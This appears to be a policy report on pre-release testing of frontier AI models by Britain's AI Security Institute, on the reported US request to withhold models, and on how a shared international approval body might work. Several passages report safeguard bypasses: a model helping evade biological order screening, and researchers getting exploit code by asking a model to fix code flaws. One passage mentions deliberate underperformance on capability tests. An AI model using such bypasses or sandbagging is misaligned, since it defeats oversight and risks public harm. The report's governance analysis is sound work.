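The American government also runs a voluntary process. Google was taking part in it with Gemini 4 Argon when it gave a first group of cybersecurity specialists access to the model in autumn 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. But companies have more reason to agree to a request from the American government than to one from the British government, because the American government can also restrict their exports.

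Developers give AISI versions of their models that the public never sees. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute tested OpenAI's models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. These tests measure what a model can do if someone steals it or gets around its refusals. They provide little information about how the public version responds to the same requests.

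The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building and securing the network, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. No human team was defending the network, so a real company might have stopped the attack. Still, AISI had planned to use the test for several months. If ten governments had to negotiate each common test, models could become able to solve it before the governments agreed on it.

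AISI's access goes beyond cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the institute's evaluations of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and monitorability (how well people can detect misbehaviour by watching the model's reasoning and actions).

SecureBio, a private organisation that tests models for biological risks, has published a more exact timetable than AISI has. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first got access.

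SecureBio reported that an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of biological orders when the separate filtering software was switched off. In response, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. SecureBio had no power to delay the release, so the improvement depended on OpenAI's willingness to act. Because a model can change during testing, two institutes would need to record exactly which version each had tested before comparing scores.

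### The American request in 2026

The dispute over British access followed American export restrictions in June 2026 that temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. American officials had found a way around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic took the models off the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. The European Commission objected that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

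British testers had already seen both models by then. The British government told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to them before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the restrictions had shown that Britain could lose access to the newest models, and the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks.

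Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only to approved partners, which did not include the UK's AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its testing before a release. According to Minval Politika, some British officials suspected that the US had requested this, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment on its decision, though it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

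AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. According to the letter, as quoted in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Anthropic had made clear when Mythos 5.1 came out that no organisation outside the United States had it. The letter is good evidence that Anthropic withheld the model, but it doesn't explain why.

Politico reported a possible reason on 24 September: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Politico relied on two unnamed sources, one of them a senior US administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The official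 said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners.

A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. With sources in both governments, the request is fairly well established, though the White House didn't immediately comment. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also states that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The timing fits, but Anthropic has not publicly given that reason.

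The extent of the restriction is also uncertain. The American official described it as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", but AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. The reported request was for a delay, so both accounts could be true if American agencies had finished their own tests of Astra first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model to AISI, but the other reports identify only Mythos 5.1.

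The news came at an awkward time for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. Donald Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. It credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

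The next day at Imperial College London, Narayan said that Britain had been working with the US government and developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries Bloomberg's report, presents the announcement as a reversal of American policy.

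In his speech, Narayan confirmed part of the Telegraph's account, saying that Britain had negotiated with Washington and that AISI had new models to test. By using the word "retain", he avoided saying that Britain had lost anything, and The Indian Express reports that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. The Telegraph remains the main source for the more specific claims that Washington formally dropped its request and did so because of Narayan's lobbying. It is unclear whether developers may now share models with Britain at any time or only after a quicker American review.

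### Whether access has resumed

Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that the request has ended. The reports named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that received the request, so it may never have applied to Google. Google had also given the model to some customers before Narayan spoke, but had not yet released it more widely.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a better test of British access, because OpenAI released it five weeks after the reported reversal. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version. AISI's published summary confirms the test but doesn't give its date. Britain therefore has access to unreleased OpenAI models again, if it ever lost it. OpenAI had shared GPT-6 Astra before the dispute became public, and no report identifies an OpenAI model that Britain didn't get to test.

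Anthropic is the company known to have withheld a model, and there appears to be no public confirmation that it has given AISI an unreleased one since. AISI says it plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models. A result for a new Claude model would help settle whether Anthropic has shared one, if AISI ran the test before the model's release.

Narayan told Bloomberg he was confident that AISI could test the latest generation of models, but he was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. He said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

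### A partial exit by a home state

The American request was in effect a partial exit. The United States stayed in the International Network and gave no notice of withdrawal, but it asked its companies to interrupt the supply of models that joint work with Britain depended on. Britain couldn't replace them because it has no major frontier developer of its own. The United States broke no treaty, because its cooperation with AISI was based on practice and on the companies' voluntary agreements.

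A request for delay can have the same result as a refusal when a release date is near. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before its release. If an American review had taken the first three weeks, SecureBio would have had one day left. Britain might still have received a model, but too late for British findings to affect the release.

The dispute also shows how informal a partial exit can be. The US government apparently needed no new law or public order. Politico's report appeared 23 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, and until then British officials could only guess whether they were dealing with one company's decision or American policy. Members of a treaty body could face the same uncertainty if a home state privately pressured its developers.

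Under a shared approval body, a missed test could affect more countries. When AISI did not test a model, Britain lost its own early view of the risks. If a shared body's lead evaluator did not test one, every member that depended on its assessment would have no basis for a decision. An American lead evaluator might still have access to the model, but the other members would then be relying on the government that had cut off their access.

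The United States might treat a binding obligation differently. A treaty could require it to share models or justify a delay, and breaking the treaty would have legal and diplomatic consequences that were absent here. Anthropic also had an easier choice than it would under a shared body, because it could release Mythos 5.1 without a British test. A company that needed the body's approval to reach several large markets would have more reason to press Washington for permission.

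The reported reversal came within six weeks of the model's release, but it depended on Britain's unusual connections. Narayan credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Kenya, also a member of the Network, would probably find it harder to bring the same people together, so a written right of access would matter more to Kenya than to Britain.

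## How would a model pass through a shared body?

A shared body would need a fixed procedure in place of the voluntary arrangements that have given Britain access to models. The closest precedent is the EU's centralised procedure for medicines, in which a company files one application and gets one decision for the whole Union. An AI body could copy most of the steps but would need a shorter timetable, because developers can replace a frontier model in less time than European regulators take to assess a drug.

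### How Europe approves a medicine

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) in Amsterdam runs the procedure, but national regulators do most of the scientific work. Their experts sit on the EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use. For each new medicine, one committee member becomes the rapporteur, or lead evaluator, and a member from another country becomes the co-rapporteur, or second evaluator. Each has a team of assessors.

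The committee has up to 210 "active" days for its assessment, according to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*. The two teams study the company's evidence and write separate reports. Other members comment on them, and peer reviewers check whether the reasoning is sound. The committee then merges the reports into one and sends the company a list of questions by day 120. The clock stops, usually for three months, while the company answers. By day 180 the committee has assessed the answers and often has more questions, which stop the clock for about another month. It adopts its opinion by day 210, and the European Commission then takes the binding decision. The assessment usually lasts about a year.

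The EU published a reform on 3 December 2026 that cuts the 210 days to 180, but most of the new rules won't apply until December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026). EMA links the shorter period to a simpler structure, with two scientific committees for human medicines instead of five.

### A six-member example

Suppose six countries, A to F, have founded a shared approval body for AI models. Most of the developers are based in A. The revenue column shows each country's share of the developers' total sales in the six countries. The figures in the next two tables are invented.

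| Member | Share of member-market revenue | Share of budget | Payment | Evaluators supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35% | €21m | 30 |
| B | 25% | 25% | €15m | 30 |
| C | 15% | 15% | €9m | 15 |
| D | 10% | 10% | €6m | 10 |
| E | 6% | 10% | €6m | 10 |
| F | 4% | 5% | €3m | 5 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | €60m | 100 |

| Workload | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Applications per year | 24 |
| Length of one assessment | 30 days |
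| Work per application | 3.5 evaluator-years |
| Evaluators busy | 84 of 100 |
| Time a model stays on sale | 180 days |
| Live approvals at any time | About 12, of which A led 4 |
| Pending applications at any time | About 2, of which A leads 1 |

The number of busy evaluators is 24 × 3.5 = 84. The number of pending applications is the yearly number multiplied by the fraction of a year that each one takes, or 24 × 30/365 ≈ 2. The same method gives the number of live approvals, 24 × 180/365 ≈ 12.

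Doing 3.5 evaluator-years of work in 30 days takes about 43 people. No member supplies that many, so even A needs the others' help to assess a model in that time.

### Why the medicines clock doesn't fit

Suppose a developer finishes a model and expects to replace it 210 days later. A 30-day assessment would leave 180 days to sell it. EMA's present 210-day clock would leave none, even if the clock never stopped, and the reformed 180-day clock would leave 30. EMA's accelerated assessment, which is for medicines of major public health interest, can still take 150 days.

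Preparation is also slow. EMA advises companies to hold a first meeting about seven months before they apply, which is longer than the model in the example stays on sale. The agency controls only part of the delay. Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines* reports that in 2022 the clock-stops, the pauses while companies answer the agency's questions, took longer on average than the assessments. To work faster, an AI body would also have to limit how long developers could take to answer questions.

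Updates cause a different problem, because a developer may change a model several times within six months of approval, while a pill normally keeps the same ingredients. Access to a model is also more dangerous than access to a drug company's file. Someone who steals the file still has to manufacture the drug, but someone who steals a model can use it as soon as they have enough computing power to run it.

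### Deciding which models need approval

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) lists the types of medicine that must go through the EU's centralised procedure. Companies may choose the procedure for others, such as those with a new active substance. A list of types would be less useful for frontier models, which are all general-purpose.

The body could instead cover every model that took more than a set amount of computing power to train. Developers can calculate the figure in advance, so they would know early whether they had to apply. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggest this as an initial filter but warn that better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less computing power. A threshold based on test scores would catch those models. But someone has to run the tests first, and a developer that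 wanted to avoid the approval process would have a reason not to try to get the best performance out of its model.

It would probably work best to have developers report every model above the computing threshold and to let the body also call in smaller models with unusually high scores. The threshold shouldn't be so low that the body receives more applications than it can review. In the example, the 16 spare evaluators could handle four more applications a year, but not five.

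Members would also have to decide who could change the threshold. The European Commission can update the list of medicines to keep up with science, but it cannot extend the scope of the procedure. An AI body under the same restriction might have to ask its members to renegotiate the founding rules each time developers found a cheaper way to train a dangerous model. Letting the body's own experts change the threshold would be quicker, but governments would have less control over which of their companies' products needed approval.

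### Submission and secure access

A developer could submit the finished model or an earlier version. Testing the finished model gives clearer results, but the developer has to wait to sell it. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available sooner and resemble the final one. How similar a proxy must be is an open scientific question. The body could start with a nearly finished version and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

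The institute also saves time by designing and reviewing its tests and drafting a report template before it receives a model. A shared body could do the same, so that six countries settle any disagreements about methods beforehand and testing can start on the first of the 30 days.

The institute asks to be able to switch off a model's safeguards, as it did with OpenAI's models. It also asks for a version with no training to refuse harmful requests, the means to train the model further, and regular technical discussions with the developer's staff. A shared body with the same access would work with the most dangerous form of each model, and the institute warns that an evaluator's work may make a system riskier than the original.

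The model could stay on the developer's computers, with evaluators connecting remotely. This would avoid creating another copy, but the developer could see the tests unless it agreed not to log them. The developer or its home state could also cut the connection. If the body instead ran the model on its own computers, it would control the tests and could finish them even during a political dispute. But it would then hold unreleased models from several competing companies, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

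Remote access seems the better starting point for a new body with unproven security, as long as the founding treaty forbids a home state from interrupting it. Under either arrangement, the body can limit how many people have access to a model. The British institute gives staff access according to their role and uses code names for companies and tests. In the example, access by role would open each model to the roughly 43 people working on it rather than to all 100 evaluators.

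### Choosing the lead and second evaluators

Members could take turns leading assessments. Rotation is easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but it would sometimes assign a model with unusual biological skills to a team that knows mainly about hacking. Choosing the most expert team each time would avoid this, but the largest members would then lead most of the assessments.

EMA combines the two methods. Under its *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles, objective criteria and methodology* (2025), committee members volunteer and the chair chooses among them based on expertise, experience and ability to deliver on time. If two teams are equally good, the chair considers how evenly the work is spread. The agency also encourages teams with assessors from several countries, who share the fee. A small member such as F, with five evaluators, could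 therefore lead an assessment with specialists from A and B on its team.

The developer's home state is the hardest case, because its evaluators may know the company best but its government has an interest in the result. EMA handles a similar conflict by ruling that someone who advised a company on a medicine should not normally assess it. If the agency makes an exception for one of the two evaluators, the other must not have advised on the medicine. An AI body could likewise let the home state provide either the lead or the second evaluator, but never both. In the example, A led only 4 of the 12 live approvals although it is home to most developers, so teams from other countries led much of the work on its companies' models.

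### Testing

EMA's assessors mainly judge evidence that the company supplies. The committee can also ask an official laboratory to test the medicine, or send inspectors to the factory without warning. An AI body could rely on the developer's own evaluations, which would save time and require less access. But the developer would then choose the tests and decide how much effort to put into them, which can affect the scores. In the Network's test of Llama, better instructions alone raised a score by several points. The body should run its own tests for the most dangerous capabilities and use the developer's results for the rest.

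The British institute divides testing into three tiers, and the results of one decide whether it goes on to the next:

| Tier | What evaluators do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to find the model's best performance, new attacks on its safeguards, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
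| Elevated | Full expert probing, and sometimes studies of how much the model helps people with a task | Several weeks |

Running the light and standard tiers one after the other takes two to four weeks, which leaves between 2 and 16 of the 30 days for peer review and a vote. These estimates are at least 22 months old, and AI tools may have sped up some of the work since then. SecureBio took 18 days from first access to its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra, but it examined only biological risks.

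Models with the largest jumps in capability would need an elevated assessment, which wouldn't fit into 30 days. The body could pause the deadline until the assessment was finished. It could also let a small group of vetted customers use the model in the meantime, which would reduce the developer's losses and show how the model behaves in practice. However, vetted customers can also leak or misuse a model, so pausing the deadline without this early access is safer when the first tests point to help with weapons.

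The second evaluator could repeat all of the lead's tests or take half of them. Repetition catches more errors, but with 43 people split about evenly into two teams, each test would get about half as much attention. Automated tests are quick enough for both teams to run, and the teams could divide the slower expert work.

### Peer review and the vote

The EMA sends both assessment reports to every committee member. An AI body would have to decide whether the other members should also see the transcripts, the full records of what the model was asked and what it produced. A summary is safer to circulate, but nobody could have used one to find the cause of Singapore's low maths score in the Llama exercise. Each of the other four countries could name one reviewer to read the transcripts on the body's own secure computers.

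The EMA committee usually reaches a consensus. When it can't, the majority view becomes its opinion, and the agency publishes the objections with the names of the members who made them. If an AI body required consensus, no government could be outvoted, but any of them could block a rival's model. Majority voting would avoid this, though the result would depend heavily on how the body counted votes.

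If each country had one vote, C, D, E and F could outvote A and B, which account for 65% of revenue. Weighting votes by revenue would let A and B decide everything. Requiring a double majority, of countries and of revenue, would prevent both outcomes. If the body required two-thirds of the weighted vote, A could block any proposal alone, because the other five have only 60%.

The body needs a default result for deadlocks. Under EU law, a company must sufficiently demonstrate its medicine's quality, safety and efficacy, or the medicine is refused. The same rule for AI would keep a model off the market until enough members voted for it, and A could use a veto to block its companies' foreign competitors. If models could go on sale unless enough members objected, A could use the veto to keep its own companies' models from being blocked.

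The burden of proof matters more for AI because the evidence is weaker. The British institute thought the science was too immature for evaluations to certify that a system is safe. A developer might never be able to prove that its model is safe in the strict sense. But if the body had to prove danger instead, it might approve a model only because its tests were poor. A more realistic standard would require the developer to show that its model stays below agreed danger thresholds under specified tests, and that its safeguards survive a serious attempt to break them.

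A company that disagrees with EMA's opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination. Different evaluators then spend up to 60 days on the points it raised, without considering new evidence. For an AI developer, 60 days is a third of a model's time on sale. Most developers would probably fix the model and apply again instead, because the new assessment would take only 30 days. Appeals would matter mainly when a developer thought the body had made a legal mistake or treated it unfairly.

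### Conditions, updates and incidents

The body would be able to approve a model with conditions, as well as approve or refuse it outright. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range from unrestricted release to no release, with deployment under additional safeguards in between. In medicines, the EU can restrict how doctors supply a drug and require further safety studies by a deadline. An AI body might approve a model only for vetted security companies, or require the developer to filter biological questions and report misuse.

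Such conditions work while the developer runs the model on its own servers, but they are much harder to enforce after people have downloaded it. The body should therefore approve online access and downloadable release separately. A developer could then start selling access while the body considered whether to allow downloads, which can't be undone.

Under the EU's reform, medicine approvals will have no time limit by default. An AI body might prefer an expiry date, because better tests or new methods of attack can make an old result unreliable. But reassessing a model that few people still use would take evaluators away from newer models. The body could instead reopen an approval when something important changed.

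The British institute lists changes that could justify new tests, including a major update, access to new tools such as web search, and a newly discovered way around the safeguards. The body couldn't keep up if it tested every small change, though that would be safest. If each of the 24 models a year had just one major update, and checking it took a fifth of the original work, the checks would need 16.8 evaluators, more than the 16 the body has to spare.

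The shared body could run automated tests after each major update and reopen the assessment only if the results changed noticeably. This would save a lot of work, but the British institute doesn't yet know how often light tests miss problems that thorough ones would find.

A shared body would have less time to act after an incident. According to TechCentral, the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began after Amazon researchers bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. In one case, the model produced code that could exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker competing models could do the same, but it could restore access only after a negotiation that it said had no rules or protocol.

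A shared body could have tested Anthropic's claim by trying the same request on competing models. If they performed equally well, shutting down only Anthropic's would have achieved little. The body would still need a rule for the days before it had an answer. It could reserve for itself the power to suspend a model, which would stop governments from using a supposed emergency against a foreign company. Or it could let each member act immediately in its own territory. The EU lets its members take temporary measures of this kind when public health urgently requires them, until the Union reaches its own decision. An AI body could adopt the same rule and make every national suspension expire after, say, 14 days unless the members confirmed it.

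Either a new team or the original one could then lead the new assessment. A new team has no earlier conclusion to defend, which is why EMA appoints different evaluators when a company appeals. The original team knows the product and can start sooner, and EMA gives that team priority when a safety problem appears in a medicine already on the market. Speed matters more than a fresh view in an emergency, so the original lead should normally return, perhaps with a new second evaluator as a check. The lead's duty would then last as long as the model is on sale, and A would have that duty for 4 of the 12 live approvals.

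## What gives a shared body the power to refuse a model?

A refusal stops a release only if the law forbids developers to release unapproved models. The six-member body in the example can test a model and vote to refuse it, but it has no police or courts to enforce that decision. Its members would have to ban unapproved models themselves or give an institution above them the power to do so. Most countries would have little to build on. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mitigating risks and controlling deployment.

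### Europe's medicines and aircraft agencies

The European Medicines Agency cannot refuse a medicine by itself. Under *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004*, its committee prepares an opinion and the European Commission decides. The Commission nearly always follows the agency's opinion. If it wants to depart from it, it must explain its reasons in detail, and representatives of the national governments vote on its draft. A refusal bans the medicine's sale throughout the EU. No national parliament has to act, because EU regulations apply directly in the member states and prevail over conflicting national laws.

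The member states accepted this when they ratified the EU treaties. The medicines reform has the same basis. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* cites two parts of the EU's treaty, a provision on public health and Article 114, which allows common rules for the internal market. Countries A to F have no such treaty, so they would have to write one or rely on six national bans.

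The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes binding decisions itself. It issues a type certificate for a new airliner to confirm that the design meets the EU's safety rules. Without that certificate, the aircraft can't normally enter service with an EU airline. National authorities still certify each aircraft on their registers. An AI body could divide the work similarly, with the shared body making one decision on the model and national authorities supervising the banks and hospitals that use it.

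EASA replaced a much weaker arrangement. From 1970, European aviation regulators cooperated through what became the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which wrote common safety codes and sent joint teams to examine new designs. The JAA was an association of regulators with no legal powers, so each national authority had to adopt the codes itself. Each authority also had to issue its own certificate after the joint team reported, and it could add conditions or delay. In 1991 the EU made some of the codes binding on its members. EASA began work in 2003, and the JAA closed in 2009.

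Suppose the body in the example works like the JAA and its experts find a model too dangerous. Five members refuse it, but B's parliament hasn't yet passed a ban, so the developer can still sell the model in B, which accounts for 25% of member-market revenue.

EASA's system would suit AI better than the medicines system because it is faster. The Commission has up to 67 days to decide on a medicine after the agency's recommendation, more than twice the length of a whole assessment in the example. The medicines system has a political advantage, though, because elected governments and the Commission answer for an unpopular refusal, so the scientists can consider only the science. It also avoids a legal difficulty, since EU courts restrict how much discretion an agency may have.

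### How much EU courts let an agency decide

The restriction comes from a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had delegated a scheme to even out scrap metal prices to two bodies under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, contested the levy it owed and won. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria, but not a discretion so wide that the recipient is in effect making economic policy.

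Britain relied on this doctrine in 2012 when it challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to restrict or ban short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The EU had granted the power after the financial crisis, and Britain argued that it gave ESMA a very large measure of political discretion. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on the case, recommended annulling the power on a different ground. He thought it went beyond what the EU could adopt as a measure to harmonise the internal market, according to the court's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013). European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) quotes his opinion, in which he also wanted to balance the usefulness of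 independent agencies against the risk of "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power".

The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the power in January 2014, in its *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council*. ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability that had cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, notify the national authorities and review each measure at least every three months. These conditions persuaded the court that the power was "precisely delineated" and open to judicial review.

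A law that let an EU agency refuse any model it considered too dangerous would probably fail this test. It would be more likely to pass if it named the dangerous capabilities, the method of testing and the scores above which a model must not go on sale. The agency would then judge whether a particular model exceeded those scores, much as EASA judges whether a design meets the rules. The comparison with ESMA is imperfect, because ESMA's bans are temporary and come after national regulators have failed to act, while an AI agency would decide first and its decisions would be permanent.

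A threshold precise enough to satisfy the court could be out of date within a year. The short-selling regulation addresses a similar problem by letting the Commission specify criteria in "delegated acts", which it can change faster than legislators can amend the law. An AI agency could propose new thresholds for the Commission to adopt. The agency's experts would then do most of the technical work, while the Commission, which is politically accountable, would decide how much danger is acceptable.

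These rules bind EU institutions, so a treaty between A and F could in principle give a shared body more discretion. National constitutions would still limit the powers each country could transfer, as American states found when they pooled the approval of life insurance.

### One insurance commission for 48 members

American states regulate insurance themselves, so a company that wants to sell the same life policy across the country would normally need dozens of approvals. The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact lets it apply once. Each member's legislature passed the agreement as its own statute, creating a joint commission whose approvals have "the force and effect of law" in the member states. According to the Insurance Compact's *2025 Annual Report*, the commission has 48 members (46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico). It approved 15,770 products between June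 2007 and the end of 2025. Companies would otherwise have needed about 559,630 state filings, or roughly 35 per product. California, Florida and New York are not members, so a shared regulator can last for years without several of the largest markets.

The Insurance Compact commission's power to refuse is much weaker than its power to approve. The *Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact* lets insurers file any product with an individual state instead, under that state's law. If the commission turns down a policy, the company can try again in Texas or Ohio. This is fairly harmless for insurance, but it would defeat the purpose of a shared AI body, because a developer whose model was refused would need only one lenient member to approve it, and people could then copy or misuse the model anywhere. To prevent this, the founding law would have to make the shared body the only route to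 the members' markets.

Even an approval can fail if it conflicts with a state's statutes. In January 2014 the insurer Amica issued a $500,000 life policy in Colorado. The policy followed a commission standard that allowed insurers to exclude suicide for the first two years, but a Colorado statute allowed the exclusion for only one. The policyholder died by suicide in March 2015, in the policy's second year. Amica refused to pay the beneficiary, Michael Wertz, and asked a federal court to uphold the refusal.

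The federal trial judge sided with Amica. On appeal, the question went to the Colorado Supreme Court, which held in *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020) that the legislature could not give the commission power to override a Colorado statute. Under the state's constitution, only the legislature makes laws. It may ask an agency to establish facts or work out the details of a law, but the agency's rules have to fit within the statute.

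Amica argued that Colorado had kept control because it could opt out of any standard. The court replied that an opt-out applies only to the future, and that a chance to reject a rule later doesn't cure an improper delegation. Colorado's insurance commissioner had a vote on the standard, but that didn't help either, because he couldn't change a statute himself. Amica also noted that interstate compacts had overridden state laws before. The court answered that Congress had approved those compacts, which gave them the force of federal law, but had not approved this one.

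The Colorado Supreme Court ruled narrowly, leaving in place the compact and any standard that doesn't conflict with a statute. But other states have similar constitutional rules, and the Insurance Compact's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Congressional Consent Position Statement* cites an independent analysis that called the possible loss of binding force a "material risk" to the compact's future. In response, the commission argues that Congress implicitly consented in 2006, when it authorised the District of Columbia to join and to delegate the necessary powers. A law about one member seems weak evidence of consent to the whole agreement, and no court had considered the argument when the commission drafted it. A separate note from the Insurance Compact cites the specialists Jeffrey Litwak and John Mayer, who observe that some courts have allowed compacts without congressional consent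 to override state law.

The commission has also tried to avoid new conflicts. Colorado law and binding court rulings forbid insurers to charge men and women different prices for long-term care insurance, but the common standards had no exception for such a rule. The Insurance Compact's *Compact Chronicles* (2026) reports that the members added one in August 2026 by the required two-thirds vote. Life insurers objected that the exception would make the rules less uniform, and Colorado's officials replied that it would help the state avoid opting out.

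A shared AI body could meet the same problem. Suppose D has a statute that lets hospitals use any model its health ministry has certified, and the body refuses one of those models. A court in D might follow the statute instead of the refusal. D's parliament could prevent this by amending the statute when D joined, if its constitution allowed the transfer of power. Norway's constitution allows such a transfer within a limited field if three-quarters of the members of parliament who vote approve it.

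The United States would be a harder case, and it matters most because of the developers based there. In 2006 a federal appeals court declined to enforce decisions on the pesticide methyl bromide that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had made after the United States joined. The judges doubted that an international body could keep making binding American law without Congress. Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by writing the ban and the danger thresholds into a statute and leaving the shared body to apply them, but it would have to amend the statute whenever the thresholds needed to change.

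### The joint medicines agency that never opened

In December 2003, Australia and New Zealand signed a treaty to replace their two medicines regulators with a joint authority, whose decisions would apply in both countries. Each parliament had to pass a law to give the authority its powers. New Zealand's government introduced a bill in 2006 but couldn't find a majority for it, partly because critics feared that the new rules would burden makers of herbal remedies and dietary supplements. The government halted the project in July 2007.

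The two prime ministers revived the plan in 2011. In November 2014 their governments abandoned it after reviewing its costs and benefits. By then the treaty had existed for almost eleven years, but it had never given anyone the power to refuse a medicine.

With only two members, the project stopped because one parliament failed to act. The insurance compact avoided this problem by letting its commission start approving products once 26 states had joined, or fewer if they had more than 40% of the premiums. An AI treaty could similarly require members with half of member-market revenue to join before the body opens. A and B, which together have 65%, could then open it, and the others could join when their parliaments were ready. C, D, E and F, with 35%, could not open it by themselves, which would be sensible because most of the developers are in A.

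### What the European Commission can do to AI models

The EU has a shared power to take a frontier model off the market, but it has no procedure for approving one. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

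The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access to the model through the developer's programming interface or source code. It can then tell the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

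Britain's AI Security Institute has none of these powers. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the two institutions in March 2025 and noted that the AI Office could investigate infringements, while the British institute could not. By then, the institute had evaluated 16 models and the office had evaluated none. This difference gives the two a reason to cooperate, but it also suggests that a new regulator may have powers before it has the staff to use them.

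Under the AI Act, a developer has to test its model, reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, but it can release the model without any decision from the Commission. If the Commission takes no action, the model stays on sale without anyone having officially found it safe. The Commission has to identify a problem and intervene, whereas an approval system would require the developer to make its case before selling the model. By the time the Commission intervenes, people may already have downloaded the model.

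A restriction by the Commission can cover all 27 EU countries at once, so much of the law needed for a shared refusal already exists. To create an approval system, EU legislators would have to forbid release before a decision and give the Commission a deadline. They would also have to decide what happens if it misses the deadline. Developers would benefit from answering questions slowly if approval were automatic, and they would be penalized for a shortage of evaluators if refusal were.

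### Voting and appeals

Governments could vote on every model, as the members do in the example, or they could vote on standards and let the body's staff apply them. In the insurance commission, two-thirds of members must support a new standard, and professional staff then check each product against it. Voting on standards makes it harder for governments to trade votes for each other's developers. It also fits the limits in *Meroni* and *Amica*, because the staff would apply rules rather than make policy. But a model may be dangerous in a way that no standard covers, so members would need to keep the right to vote on exceptional cases.

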